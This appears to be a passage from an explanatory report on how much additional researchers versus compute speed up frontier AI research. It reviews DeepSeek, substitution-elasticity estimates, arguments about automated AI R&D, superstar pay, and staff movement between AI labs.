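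This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that AI research gets harder at the same rate as chip design. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so a chip company that bought expensive equipment increased its measured effort without hiring anyone. By that measure, AI companies' effort has probably grown much faster than their staffs, since they spend so much on experimental compute. Research productivity can also fall because more people duplicate one another's work, even if ideas aren't getting harder to find.

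As research got harder, chip companies kept up the pace of progress for four decades by spending more. This suggests that a lack of ideas can look much like a lack of money or people.

### DeepSeek

If good ideas can make up for a lack of compute, a small group with them should be able to overtake richer rivals. DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, is the best-known test. Its main papers from December 2024 and January 2025 each list roughly 200 contributors, and one of the lists includes people who labelled data or handled business matters. OpenAI had thousands of employees by then, though many did no research.

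DeepSeek's researchers invented at least two methods that Epoch AI regards as signs of great research taste. One, multi-head latent attention (MLA), compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed. DeepSeek reported that its second main model needed 93 percent less memory for this data than its predecessor. Another, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reduces the computing resources needed to train a model on problems with checkable answers. Many developers had used an additional model to estimate how well the model being trained was doing. With GRPO, the model being trained instead generates several answers to the same question, and the training rewards those that score above the group's average.

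In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to o1 on some tests, four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It guesses that o1 took ten times as many, but calls that figure speculative.

But OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models work, and several other laboratories followed within months. Once rivals know a method is possible, they can put all their effort into it. A small academic team similarly came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite having limited information. R1 is therefore good evidence that about 200 people can catch up quickly with a proven idea, but much weaker evidence that they would have found the idea first.

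Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could "out-think" them. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to look for efficient methods, and laboratories with less compute lose less of it when a risky experiment fails, because their training runs are smaller. But laboratories with more compute can test more ideas at large scale, and they gain more from methods like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Google and OpenAI developed the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. They had many of the best researchers as well as large amounts of compute, so their record alone doesn't show that compute was the reason for these advances.

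Poorer laboratories can copy new methods, but so can richer ones. DeepSeek publishes its models and many of its methods, so OpenAI and Google can use them too. Training on a stronger model's answers favors the weaker laboratory more, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that such training could cut the compute a laboratory needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, but acknowledges that the evidence is limited and that another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change this.

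Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, and blamed the restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. He had an obvious interest in seeing those restrictions lifted, but his complaint fits what DeepSeek did next. The group had enough good ideas to come within months of OpenAI, though the evidence so far suggests it still needed the chips.

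## Models and estimates of what more researchers would add

DeepSeek made up for part of its chip shortage with better methods, so good research can replace at least some compute. How much a company gains by hiring more researchers depends on how much compute they can replace. A company short of chips can keep speeding up by adding people if researchers and compute are close substitutes, but if they are strong complements, the new researchers will soon lack the compute to run their experiments. Economists have a standard formula for this relationship, and several groups have tried to estimate its parameters.

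### The formula and its ceiling

Economists mostly use the formula to relate an economy's output to its workers and machines. For AI research it becomes:

P = (a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

P is the pace of progress in methods, L is research labour and C is compute for research. Each is a multiple of its present level, so all three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters today. If a is 0.5, adding 1 percent more researchers would speed up progress by 0.5 percent, and so would adding 1 percent more compute. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so people and compute are complements if ρ is negative and substitutes if it is positive.

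Suppose that a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, and that a company doubles its research staff without buying any chips. Two to the power of −0.2 is about 0.87. The average of 0.87 (for labour) and 1 (for compute) is 0.935, and raising that to the power of −5 gives 1.4, so progress is 1.4 times as fast as before. With ten times the researchers, it is about 2.8 times as fast. As the staff grows, the labour term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term of 0.5. Since 0.5 to the power of −5 is 32, progress cannot exceed 32 times its present pace unless the company also adds compute.

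At ρ = 0 the formula becomes L^a × C^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. With a = 0.5 and compute unchanged, doubling the staff multiplies the pace by the square root of 2, or about 1.41, and 100 times the staff gives 10 times the pace. The pace keeps rising without limit as staff is added. The table shows the pace for other values of ρ, with the same a and compute.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 2× the researchers | 10× | 100× | Ceiling |
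|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38× | 2.4× | 3.9× | About 6× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40× | 2.8× | 6.0× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41× | 3.0× | 7.7× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× | 10× | None |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 1.47× | 4.6× | 35× | None |

Doubling the staff gives nearly the same result in every row, so disagreements about ρ are mostly about a future in which AI systems multiply research labour by hundreds or thousands. The weight a matters much more to a company estimating what it would gain by hiring. With ρ = −0.2, doubling the staff speeds up progress by 14 percent if a = 0.2 and by 73 percent if a = 0.8. The ceiling also depends on a. It is about 3 when a = 0.2 and over 3,000 when a = 0.8, so the figure of 32 depends as much on the choice of a = 0.5 as on the choice of ρ.

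### What four companies' spending implies

The usual estimates of ρ come from other industries, especially manufacturing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to produce one for AI in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by looking at how companies react to prices. When wages rise and chips get cheaper, a company will buy more compute per employee if compute can do some of the employees' job. If it can't, the company will keep the ratio about the same. In symbols, with σ for the elasticity of substitution:

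ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 1 doubles its compute per employee. With σ = 2.58 it buys six times as much per employee, and with σ = 0 the amount per employee stays the same.

Whitfill and Wu collected yearly figures for DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. They report 27 observations, although the years they list add up to 25. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a data firm that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. This isn't a problem if the share of researchers stayed constant, but the technical share of staff at Anthropic recently fell by five percentage points in a year.

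For wages, they divided total staff costs by headcount where a company had published accounts, which covered DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the remaining years, they used job postings, news reports and websites where employees share their salaries, and assumed that salary is 40 percent of total pay. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips they thought each company was using at the time.

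Data on research compute was the hardest to find. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided Epoch AI's estimates of training compute by three for every company and every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cites a very different split for OpenAI in the same year, with 90 percent for experiments and 10 percent for final runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research and training. An error in the ratio would affect only the constant in the equation if it was the same in every year, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, σ is wrong too.

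With these data, the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of compute. Models have grown so much that researchers learn less about the next model from an experiment of a given size than they once did. Researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, so Whitfill and Wu divided research compute by the compute of a frontier run to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and near-frontier experiments are perfect complements.

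Both results come from the fact that companies' spending has shifted from wages towards compute. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of what it was, while a frontier run comes to need 100 times as many calculations. Raw compute is then ten times cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment is ten times more expensive. If raw compute is the important input, companies are spending a larger share of their money on something that got cheaper, as they would if it were replacing people. If near-frontier experiments are the important input, companies are spending a larger share on something that got more expensive, which they would do only if they couldn't manage without it.

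Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute model were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not change its estimate. Doing so made the estimate collapse, which is some evidence against the model. But the near-frontier model has a worse problem. Research compute is always a third of training compute in these data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes for any company. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which largely explains why the equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation.

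Taken literally, the near-frontier result is hard to believe. OpenAI grew from 52 people in 2016 to thousands in 2024. If the number of experiments stayed constant and additional people were useless without more experiments, nearly all of that hiring added nothing to research. Some of the new employees sold products, but OpenAI is unlikely to have kept paying so much to recruit researchers who didn't help.

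Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with parts of the data left out or calculated differently:

| Data | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated another way | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative wages predicted from local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

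The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but with the other method for compute prices, the raw-compute elasticity is 0.89, which would make compute and researchers complements because it is below 1. The margin of error for that estimate includes 1, as does the one for the years since 2020. Every series in the data also rises or falls steadily over time, so it is hard to tell whether AI companies were responding to prices or spending more on chips because investors gave them more money each year over the decade.

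The study remains the only estimate of its kind for frontier companies, and later work treats it cautiously. Cunningham and colleagues consider the form of the relation between researchers, AI systems and experimental compute unclear. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites Whitfill and Wu when it says that experimental compute may be a strong complement to labour, and leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

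### How much weight researchers carry

For a company deciding whom to hire, estimates of a should be more useful than estimates of ρ, because ordinary hiring depends more on a. Two studies have estimated it, both starting from the Cobb-Douglas case, ρ = 0.

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) studied about five decades of AI progress. They measured output by counting AI papers and patents and tracking scores on tests such as image recognition and computer chess. They also combined 8,858 task-dataset pairs into an index that works somewhat like a stock-market index. For compute, they added up American investment in computers, adjusted for falling prices and wear. For labour, they counted everyone in the United States who worked as a computer scientist or systems analyst.

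Douglas and Verstyuk set the weight of labour at 0.8 and that of compute at 0.2, because pay accounts for about 80 percent of the value produced in American research and development firms. They used this share instead of estimating the weight of labour from these series. Their choice relies on a textbook result that in a competitive market where managers combine inputs sensibly, each input's share of income equals its weight in the formula. A manager who got more from the last dollar spent on staff than from the last one spent on equipment would move money to staff until the difference disappeared.

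With those weights, the model followed the papers and patents quite well. It also offers a neat explanation of why research output grew so much more slowly than computing power. Compute doubled about every two years, so it grew 32-fold in ten years, and 32 to the power of 0.2 is 2. Papers and patents did double about every ten years. (Growth in the workforce should have added something on top, which this simple sum ignores.)

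In this model, compute was the main driver of progress because it grew so fast, but the same percentage increase in researchers would have added far more. Doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74 percent, compared with 15 percent for doubling compute. The field would have needed only 2.4 times as many researchers to match the gain from a 32-fold increase in compute.

These conclusions depend on labour's weight of 0.8, which comes from research firms in general and may be far too high for frontier AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models. By Douglas and Verstyuk's method, labour's weight at a frontier developer would then be nearer 0.33, and doubling the number of researchers would raise output by 26 percent. The model's good fit is little evidence for the higher weight, because almost any combination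 of two growing inputs will follow a growing output fairly well. Douglas and Verstyuk also accept that research productivity may have been growing, which would change how much of the growth in output to attribute to each input.

Their measures are also very broad. Douglas and Verstyuk count systems analysts, most of whom have never worked on AI, and assume that AI research used a constant share of all computers. That share has almost certainly grown, since Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. The index of test scores doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers and patents grew. They think faster growth in AI's compute could explain part of the difference.

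An earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), did estimate the weights from AI research itself. It gathered 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 for labelling images or finding objects in them, and recorded each model's compute and its improvement over the usual baseline at the time. To measure each research team's human capital, meaning its skill and size, the study trained a neural network on 49,251 papers. The network used the authors' track records to predict a paper's citations and the quality of the journal that would publish it. It combined the information about each team into a single number, which served as the measure of human capital.

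Besiroglu and colleagues found that, with both tasks combined, 1 percent more human capital was associated with a 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster rate of improvement, and 1 percent more compute with a 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster rate. Across all versions of the analysis, a company making the best use of its research budget would spend 29 to 44 percent of it on compute and the rest on people. Their estimates of the elasticity of substitution clustered closely around 1. That supports the case in which adding researchers has no ceiling, at least over the range of team sizes and amounts of compute in their data.

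Their weights for people and compute add up to less than 0.5, whereas those in the standard formula add up to 1. If these figures are right, a group that doubled both its people and its compute would improve its models only about 34 to 39 percent faster, whereas the standard formula predicts it would improve them twice as fast. The ceiling of 32 therefore comes from a formula that may overstate the effect of even small increases.

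Human capital has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge, so doubling it is not the same as doubling the number of researchers. Teams with strong publication records may also have better data and more help from engineers, which would make skill look more valuable than it is. The study measured the compute behind published models, so it missed the failed experiments that use much of a frontier developer's budget. Most of the published models were also tiny by today's standards.

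The estimates can be converted into the gain from doubling the research staff while compute stays fixed, if we treat human capital as though it were a headcount:

| Basis | Weight of researchers | Gain from doubling the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example with ρ = −0.2 | 0.5, assumed | 40% |
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 0.8, from pay in research firms | 74% |
| Salary share cited by Cunningham and colleagues | About 0.33 | 26% |
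| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.28 to 0.30 | 21% to 23% |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | Not estimated separately | None, if experiments are already the limit |

The figures in the twenties deserve the most weight because they come from AI research or AI budgets. They also fall within the rough range of 7 to 36 percent implied by the guesses of Forethought's interviewees. All of them suggest that doubling the staff would fall far short of doubling the pace of progress, though none shows that additional researchers would contribute nothing.

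### How high could the ceiling be?

Tom Davidson examined the ceiling in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He was replying to Epoch AI, which had cited an elasticity of 0.7 in American manufacturing as a sign of what to expect in AI research. That elasticity corresponds to ρ = −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6, meaning that even an unlimited supply of researchers far better than any human could make progress only about six times as fast. Davidson's understanding is that other economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100.

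Davidson thinks such estimates overstate how much compute limits AI research. They typically come from workplaces where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, so applying them to a thousandfold increase in labour extrapolates far beyond the data. They also tend to cover short periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well at first, but over several years its managers can redesign the work around them. He notes that ρ = 0 describes whole economies well over long periods.

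Bottlenecks may also limit the gains from better researchers less than the gains from more researchers. Economic estimates are based on adding workers of the same kind, whereas a brilliant researcher might design an experiment that makes ten other experiments unnecessary. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was a factor of six. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but they are consistent with the large offers companies make to a few people.

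Davidson also questions whether a shortage of one complementary input would limit all progress, as it does in the formula. Researchers might run smaller experiments, stop failing ones earlier or improve the tools around a finished model, and only one of these approaches needs to work. A company with plenty of people and few chips would choose the approach that used the fewest chips.

He concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly by working backwards from the ceilings he finds plausible. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he judged a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 "kinda implausible", and he looked for values of ρ that avoid both. The ceiling of 32 in the worked example is therefore one well-informed person's judgement of roughly the lowest believable value, not a measurement. Someone who finds a ceiling of 10 believable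 can reject it without contradicting any data.

Several of Davidson's arguments are also stronger for AI workers than for human recruits. He suggests that fast-thinking AI workers might reorganise research within days. A company that hires 2,000 people has to train them, find them managers and wait for them to learn how to share the chips. Short-run estimates such as ρ = −0.4 may therefore describe ordinary hiring better than his range does, though for a doubling of staff the multiplier varies only from 1.38 to 1.41.

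### A company with slow staff

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland began by asking what a company would lose with much less labour, rather than what it would gain with much more. They imagined three companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a frontier developer in the near future. SlowCorp has fewer and less talented employees, who have only a week to work where NormalCorp's have a year, as if they worked at a fiftieth of the speed. AutomatedCorp has a huge staff of AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one.

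| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a frontier company | Like today's frontier companies after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |
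| Chips per researcher (calculated) | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. If so, cutting labour this much makes progress at least ten times slower with the same total compute. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in kind and adds even more people, so it should make progress at least ten times faster, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp barely faster has to explain why extra labour stops helping much at just the level today's companies have reached.

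The obvious objection is that gains and losses need not be symmetrical. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat field, which would yield far less with a hundredth of the water but hardly any more with 100 times as much. The formula behaves the same way whenever people and compute are complements. SlowCorp has 250 times less total working time than NormalCorp. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, and ignoring differences in talent, SlowCorp would be 33 times slower, while a company with 250 times more working time than NormalCorp would be only about 8 times faster. At ρ = 0 both factors are 16. Within this family of formulas, assuming symmetry is the same as assuming ρ = 0, so the comparison can't prove to someone who already suspects a ceiling that there isn't one.

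They also adjust for some of the other differences between the two steps. Large groups duplicate work and get in one another's way, so they gave SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff but gave AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's staff. In effect they assume that doubling a staff of 800 adds about 62 percent to its useful labour, and doubling a staff of 4,000 about 23 percent. These figures are assumptions, but they matter for human hiring. If useful labour rises by only 23 percent, the formula with a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2 gives an 11 percent faster pace rather than a 40 percent faster one.

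People may also spend much of a single week getting started, so Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks. The number of chips per person is harder to correct for. Nobody has organised research in which each person directs 625,000 chips, and 800 people would probably waste most of them in their first week. SlowCorp might then fail because the change was sudden, rather than because it lacked staff. A company that had always worked with slow staff and abundant chips might have developed automatic searches that needed very little human attention.

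Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people but have the same amount of compute. The aliens could argue that more or faster researchers would hardly help them, because their progress depends on compute. We can see that they would be wrong, and it is hard to rule out that we are making the same mistake about faster minds. But the aliens could check their own laboratories. If they found unused chips everywhere and nobody asking for more, they would know that a shortage of labour was holding them back.

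### Is today's ratio of staff to compute special?

Greenblatt raised a related objection to Davidson's use of the formula. Davidson sets a = 0.5, which assumes that people and compute matter equally today, and calculates the ceiling from there. But someone could have made the same assumption in 2012, when researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the current AI boom. The formula treats both inputs alike, so with ρ = −0.2 that person would have concluded that no amount of extra compute could make progress more than 32 times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since then.

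Suppose that people and compute mattered equally in 2012, and that compute has since grown ten million times and the research workforce 100 times. With ρ = −0.2, 1 percent more compute would now add only 0.09 percent to the pace of progress, while 1 percent more researchers would add 0.91 percent. Companies would then be eager to hire researchers and have little reason to buy more chips. In reality they compete fiercely for chips and spend a growing share of their money on them. Either people and compute mattered very unequally in 2012 and just happen to be balanced now, or they replace each other more easily than ρ = −0.2 implies.

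Davidson found this a persuasive objection to the simple formula, and it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2. He defended the assumption that neither researchers nor compute is a hard limit today. Laboratories pay very high salaries for top researchers, and those researchers ask for more compute, so more of either must be quite valuable.

He thought the objection was much weaker if the formula counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, as Whitfill and Wu's alternative model does. Training runs have grown along with companies' compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has not grown ten million times and may even have fallen. The ratio of researchers to experiments has therefore changed far less than the ratio of researchers to chips, and strong complementarity no longer conflicts with the history. Strong complementarity would also explain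 why companies spend more on compute although calculations have become cheaper, because they have to buy more just to keep running the same number of experiments.

In his original note, Davidson gave two reasons to doubt that near-frontier experiments are so important. First, researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's compute. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in methods should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. The second reason is not conclusive, because the leading companies could have kept up their own number of experiments by buying a larger share of the world's chips, and because growth in the number of researchers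 over the same period could have hidden a slowdown.

The same dispute came up in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. One suggestion was that a company that couldn't run enough near-frontier experiments could build smaller models. AutomatedCorp might aim for a training run of 10²⁵ operations instead of one about a thousand times larger, so it could run many experiments near that size. It would lose the equivalent of a little over four years of progress in methods, but a company working 20 times as fast could recover that in a few months. A commenter who stressed the need for large experiments called this strategy plausible, but doubted that tests on models the size of GPT-2 could ever have led to reasoning models or tool use.

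Building smaller models would be much less attractive to a company that can recruit only humans. If doubling its staff makes progress 25 percent faster, it would gain one extra year of progress every four years. It would need about sixteen years to recover the progress it gave up by building smaller models, and its rivals would be selling better models in the meantime.

The gain from hiring more researchers depends partly on what kind of improvement they are looking for. They can use small models, and little additional compute, to look for improvements that help equally at every scale. But small tests would miss most of the value of a method like the Transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues found helps more as models grow. The researchers Forethought interviewed were unsure how far many small experiments could replace large ones. Without better evidence on this, hiring looks more likely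 to speed up small, steady improvements than the search for another method whose advantage grows with scale.

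## Pay, poaching and the effect of losing or gaining researchers

Doubling a company's research staff would probably speed up its progress by about a quarter, but that estimate is for typical recruits. AI companies pay far more, tens of millions of dollars, for a few researchers they consider exceptional. Such high pay suggests that these researchers are scarce, but it doesn't show that a shortage of talent holds back progress more than anything else does, although many observers take it as proof.

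### What companies pay

Epoch AI estimates that AI postdocs earn around $50,000 a year, most researchers at frontier developers about $1 million, and superstars over $30 million. The figure for most frontier researchers comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees share their pay. The superstar figure is the least certain because it comes from news reports.

Some of the largest reported figures come from Altman, whose company competes with Meta. According to Ma, he said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly pay above that. One offer in the industry reportedly exceeded $1 billion. Zuckerberg has disputed many of the reported figures. Headlines can also overstate yearly pay, because companies often pay such packages largely in shares over several years. But even at half the reported figures, a few researchers would still earn many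 times as much as their colleagues.

The other premise, that companies pay for what is scarce, would equally imply that compute limits progress. A hundred researchers paid $30 million a year each would cost $3 billion a year, while OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. These totals don't show which input OpenAI most wants to increase.

If managers spend sensibly, the last $30 million spent on researchers helps the company about as much as the last $30 million spent on chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, $30 million pays for about 1,100 chips running all year. A $30 million offer to a researcher therefore suggests that the company expects the researcher to be worth at least as much as a year's use of those chips. We can't infer that researchers are scarcer than chips, because the company is buying both.

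The pay of ordinary frontier researchers may be better evidence of a shortage than the pay of stars. If only stars were scarce, companies could fill their other research posts with postdocs for a small fraction of $1 million. Companies apparently don't think they can, which is consistent with a shortage of people with frontier experience. But postdocs accept low pay partly because they hope for an academic career, and companies may pay researchers well partly to stop them from taking what they know to a competitor.

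### The superstar effect

Small differences in ability can produce enormous differences in reward, which the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. In the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics, for example, Usain Bolt beat the silver medallist by 0.12 seconds and got nearly all the attention. According to Epoch AI, the effect requires that one person's work reach a large market and that more workers be a poor substitute for better ones.

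Wage data reflect the effect of a large market. An actor at the 90th percentile of earnings makes 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while a truck driver at the 90th percentile makes only 1.4 times as much as the median driver. The gap is wider for actors because any number of people can watch the same film, while a driver can drive only one truck. AI models are more like films, since almost a billion people use ChatGPT and the same few models serve them all. If one researcher's extra skill made those models worth ten cents a year more to each of a billion users, it would be worth $100 million a year. A private tutor who made the same difference to each of 100 students would add $10 a year.

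The condition about quantity is harder to check. Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that runs ten experiments. A superstar learns from three of them, while very good researchers all learn from the same two, so a company that hires fifty very good researchers still gets two insights.

Suppose each insight is worth $50 million to the company, and plenty of very good researchers will work for $1 million. One of them produces two insights, worth $100 million, which leaves the company $99 million after pay. A superstar produces three, worth $150 million, so the company could pay up to $51 million and be no worse off. The superstar is only 1.5 times as productive but could earn about 50 times as much, because the company can't get the third insight any other way.

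Now change one assumption. Each very good researcher still has a one-in-five chance of learning from any given experiment, but these chances are independent, so different people learn from different experiments. Two of them together would then get 3.6 insights on average:

10 × (1 − 0.8²) = 3.6

That is more than the superstar's three, and it costs $2 million. A superstar with a three-in-ten chance per experiment would be worth about 1.6 very good researchers, so the company would pay at most about $1.6 million. The superstar's maximum pay has fallen from $51 million to $1.6 million even though the researchers' skills haven't changed. That maximum depends on how much researchers' insights overlap, which nobody has measured at a frontier developer.

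Hiring more researchers brings diminishing returns even when their insights are independent. The first very good researcher adds 2 insights, the second 1.6 and the tenth fewer than 0.3. Epoch AI mentions a similar model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which researchers search for ideas independently and the value of each additional researcher falls exponentially. Superstars' pay also depends on how many there are, because another may add little to a company that already has several.

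None of this proves that the differences in skill are small. Research takes several skills, such as designing algorithms, writing reliable code and coordinating thousands of chips, and their effects may multiply. If they do, someone who is 1.5 times as good as a colleague at each of five skills would be 7.6 times as productive. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researchers' quality, since the available tests use small, isolated tasks. Companies may also misjudge it. A thirtyfold gap in pay could come from a thirtyfold gap in ability or from a much smaller one.

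### Racing, secrets and scarce compute

A company may also value a researcher for reasons that have little to do with the field's overall progress. Suppose having the best model brings in an extra $1 billion a month until rivals catch up. A researcher who gets the next model out three days earlier is then worth about $100 million to the company. The rest of the world gets a better model three days sooner, or no sooner if a rival was about to release one just as good. Epoch AI compares this to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society.

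Researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. If a failed training run cost $50 million, someone who remembers why it failed could save a new employer that money. Part of that person's pay is then for what a previous employer learned from compute it had already bought. Companies sometimes sue over leaked secrets. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from prospective hires.

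Many highly paid researchers are also managers. Noam Brown, for example, recently described himself as a manager at OpenAI. If a good manager makes a team of 50 people 10 percent more productive, the effect is like adding five researchers, even if the manager has no unusual ideas about AI.

Scarce compute can itself raise the pay of people with good judgement, which is the most serious problem for the argument from pay. Suppose a laboratory has ten proposals for experiments, of which four would lead to an improvement. Someone who chooses at random finds fewer of them than someone who always picks the good ones first:

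| Experiments the laboratory can run | Improvements found by random choice (average) | Improvements found by perfect choice | Gain from perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4 | 0 |

Judgement about which proposals to test has no value in a laboratory with enough compute to test all ten. If the laboratory can test only four or five, a researcher who always chooses correctly will still find all four improvements. The shortage of chips would then be the reason for the enormous salary. A laboratory that can run only one experiment has less use for a star researcher, who would have little to direct. This may be one reason why the highest offers come from companies that already have a lot of compute.

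Some researchers are known for "yolo runs", the industry's term for single training runs that combine many ambitious changes. Most people would have to test the changes separately. If a researcher's intuition is good enough to get ten changes right at once, the company saves nine runs, so that intuition is worth more when runs are more expensive.

High pay at the top could reflect a shortage of exceptional people, but a shortage of compute would explain it equally well. It is weak evidence that companies need more researchers. If they did, and if several good researchers could do the work of one exceptional researcher, they would presumably hire thirty people at $1 million each instead of one at $30 million.

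### Meta's hiring campaign

If talent were the main constraint, a company that hired enough top researchers should pull ahead. Meta came closest to trying this in 2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers. Besides making the offers Altman complained about, it invested $14.3 billion in Scale, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for a new superintelligence team.

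Axios reports that several of Meta's prized recruits quickly left, some for OpenAI. Such departures waste bonuses and also hurt research teams, which rely on trust and on knowledge that builds up over years. Smaller companies have lost people too. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines within a year, and Sutskever's company, SSI, lost its chief executive to Meta.

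The models Meta has built since its hiring campaign are a poor measure of what the recruits contributed, because hiring was only one of the things that changed. Meta also gained closer access to a supplier of training data, reorganised its research, spent heavily on chips and could use methods that DeepSeek and others had published. Its next models should therefore have improved even if the recruits had contributed nothing. A weak model wouldn't show that the recruits were useless either, since it might have been weaker without them. To isolate their effect, we would need to compare Meta with a company that had the same chips, data and managers but not the new staff.

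### Who gains and who loses staff

Zeki Data, whose count of 20,900 research and engineering staff covers ten companies, also tracked moves between them. Nolan reports how many people joined the main developers in these roles for each one who left:

| Company | Arrivals for each departure | Period | Average growth in these roles since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% a year |
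| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% a year |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% a year |

DeepMind's ratio has fallen a long way from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. But its latest figure covers a single quarter, more recent than the year Zeki used for the other companies, so the different dates may explain part of the gaps between companies.

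The ratio also combines retention with hiring speed. If two companies each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100, but one hires 2,200 and the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2, although both lost a tenth of their staff. If 2025 was a typical year for growth, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. By this rough estimate, Anthropic keeps its staff better, with a departure rate about a third of OpenAI's, but faster hiring also contributed to its much higher ratio.

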